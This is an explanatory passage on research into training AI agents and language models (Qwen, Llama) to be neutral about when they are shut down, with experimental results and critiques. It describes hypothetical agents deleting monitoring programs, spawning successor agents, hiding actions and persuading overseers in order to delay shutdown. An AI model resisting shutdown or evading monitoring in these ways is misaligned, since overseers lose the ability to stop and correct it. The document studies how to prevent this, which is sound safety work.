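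The argument depends on resistance reducing the robot's reward. Suppose the robot could delete a monitoring program that slows it down, and so earn 11 if shut down early and 31 if shut down late. A neutral robot would delete the program, even if this also made the robot harder to switch off. Thornley and colleagues think resisting reduces reward in almost all situations, but they acknowledge exceptions.

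An agent might also create other agents to carry on its work after it is shut down. In a reply published with the later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers concedes that neutrality doesn't rule this out if the extra agents help with the task however long the run lasts. The researcher adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide its actions in order to delay shutdown. People would therefore be more likely to notice them, unless hiding them required no sacrifice or helped with the task itself.

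### Neural networks and language models

Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid, so their results don't show whether neutrality carries over to new grids. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected version of a training grid. They used PPO and A2C, with 100 million training steps and five random seeds for each.

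On the new grids, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. They scored 11% higher for usefulness than ordinary agents when both were trained with PPO, and 18% higher with A2C, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids. Giving ordinary agents some other source of randomness would test this explanation.

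The researchers also fine-tuned language models. An early prompt described a grid with two coins, one worth 2 and the other worth 4, and offered five courses of action. The model could reach the coin worth 4 only by pressing a button for extra time. The later version of the study used 2,048 prompts covering 40 kinds of task. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option for a short run, and a good and a bad option for a long one. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by current standards.

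On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% after it. Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost never chose a bad option.

A harder test was whether the models would also stop paying to delay shutdown, which they had not practised. Each of another 500 prompts let the model make a longer run more likely. As in the robot example, this raised its average score but lowered its score for every given length. The results were:

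| Model | Average probability of delaying shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where delaying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

This is evidence that the training carried over to a different kind of choice. But a fully neutral agent would never choose to delay, and a model that chose its answers with these probabilities would still do so in roughly a quarter of cases. Some of the change might come from fine-tuning in general, because Cullen and colleagues compared the trained models with the original ones rather than with models fine-tuned on similar prompts with an ordinary reward.

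Three further sets of 200 prompts tested whether the models had learned the intended rule. Qwen mostly had. It favoured delaying shutdown when this improved its score for each length, was nearly indifferent when delay left the score unchanged, and leaned against delay when it lowered the score. Llama was reluctant to delay even when this improved its score for every length. It may have learned something closer to "don't interfere with shutdown", which might be safer in some situations but isn't the rule the theory relies on.

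In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly that it could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. All of these tests used written multiple-choice questions, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents on longer computer tasks.

Longer tasks may also make the training harder to set up. DReST requires many runs that look identical to the agent (32 per series in these experiments), and an agent that could read a clock or its own saved files might be able to tell them apart.

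### What indifference costs

The measure of usefulness in these studies doesn't count what the agent loses by choosing a short run. On the main grid, ignoring discounting, a perfect DReST agent would collect coins worth an average of 2.5 per run, compared with 3 for an agent that always pressed the button, yet both would score 1 for usefulness. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. If the button led to coins worth 100, the DReST agent would still press it only half the time.

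Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. The dodger ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail, much as the agent ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the total value of the coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs, the preference the researchers want to avoid. They expect neutral agents to be useful in practice because these agents still try to do well however long they run. They have not yet tested this by measuring total performance.

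How much usefulness an agent loses from this training probably depends on how much of its job involves keeping itself running. A program that answers questions might lose little. A robot that has to recharge could be a problem if an empty battery counts as a shutdown. Recharging takes time from the robot's work and its main benefit is a longer run, so a fully neutral robot might not do it.

Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup for agents that have learned the wrong goals and might not care about people's wishes. They expect neutrality to be easier to teach than good goals because it is a simple rule and the length of a run is easy to observe. The language-model results offer some support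 for this, but nobody has yet compared how well training for neutrality and training for good goals carry over to new situations.

DReST would be a poor reward for an evader if capture counted as another way for a run to end, because the best policy would then be to get caught early as often as late. A drone that should dodge its pursuers but accept its operator's off switch would need a reward that treats capture and shutdown differently, such as one that penalizes capture but leaves the drone indifferent to shutdown. The published experiments have only one kind of ending, so they don't show whether an agent can learn to avoid one kind while staying indifferent to another.
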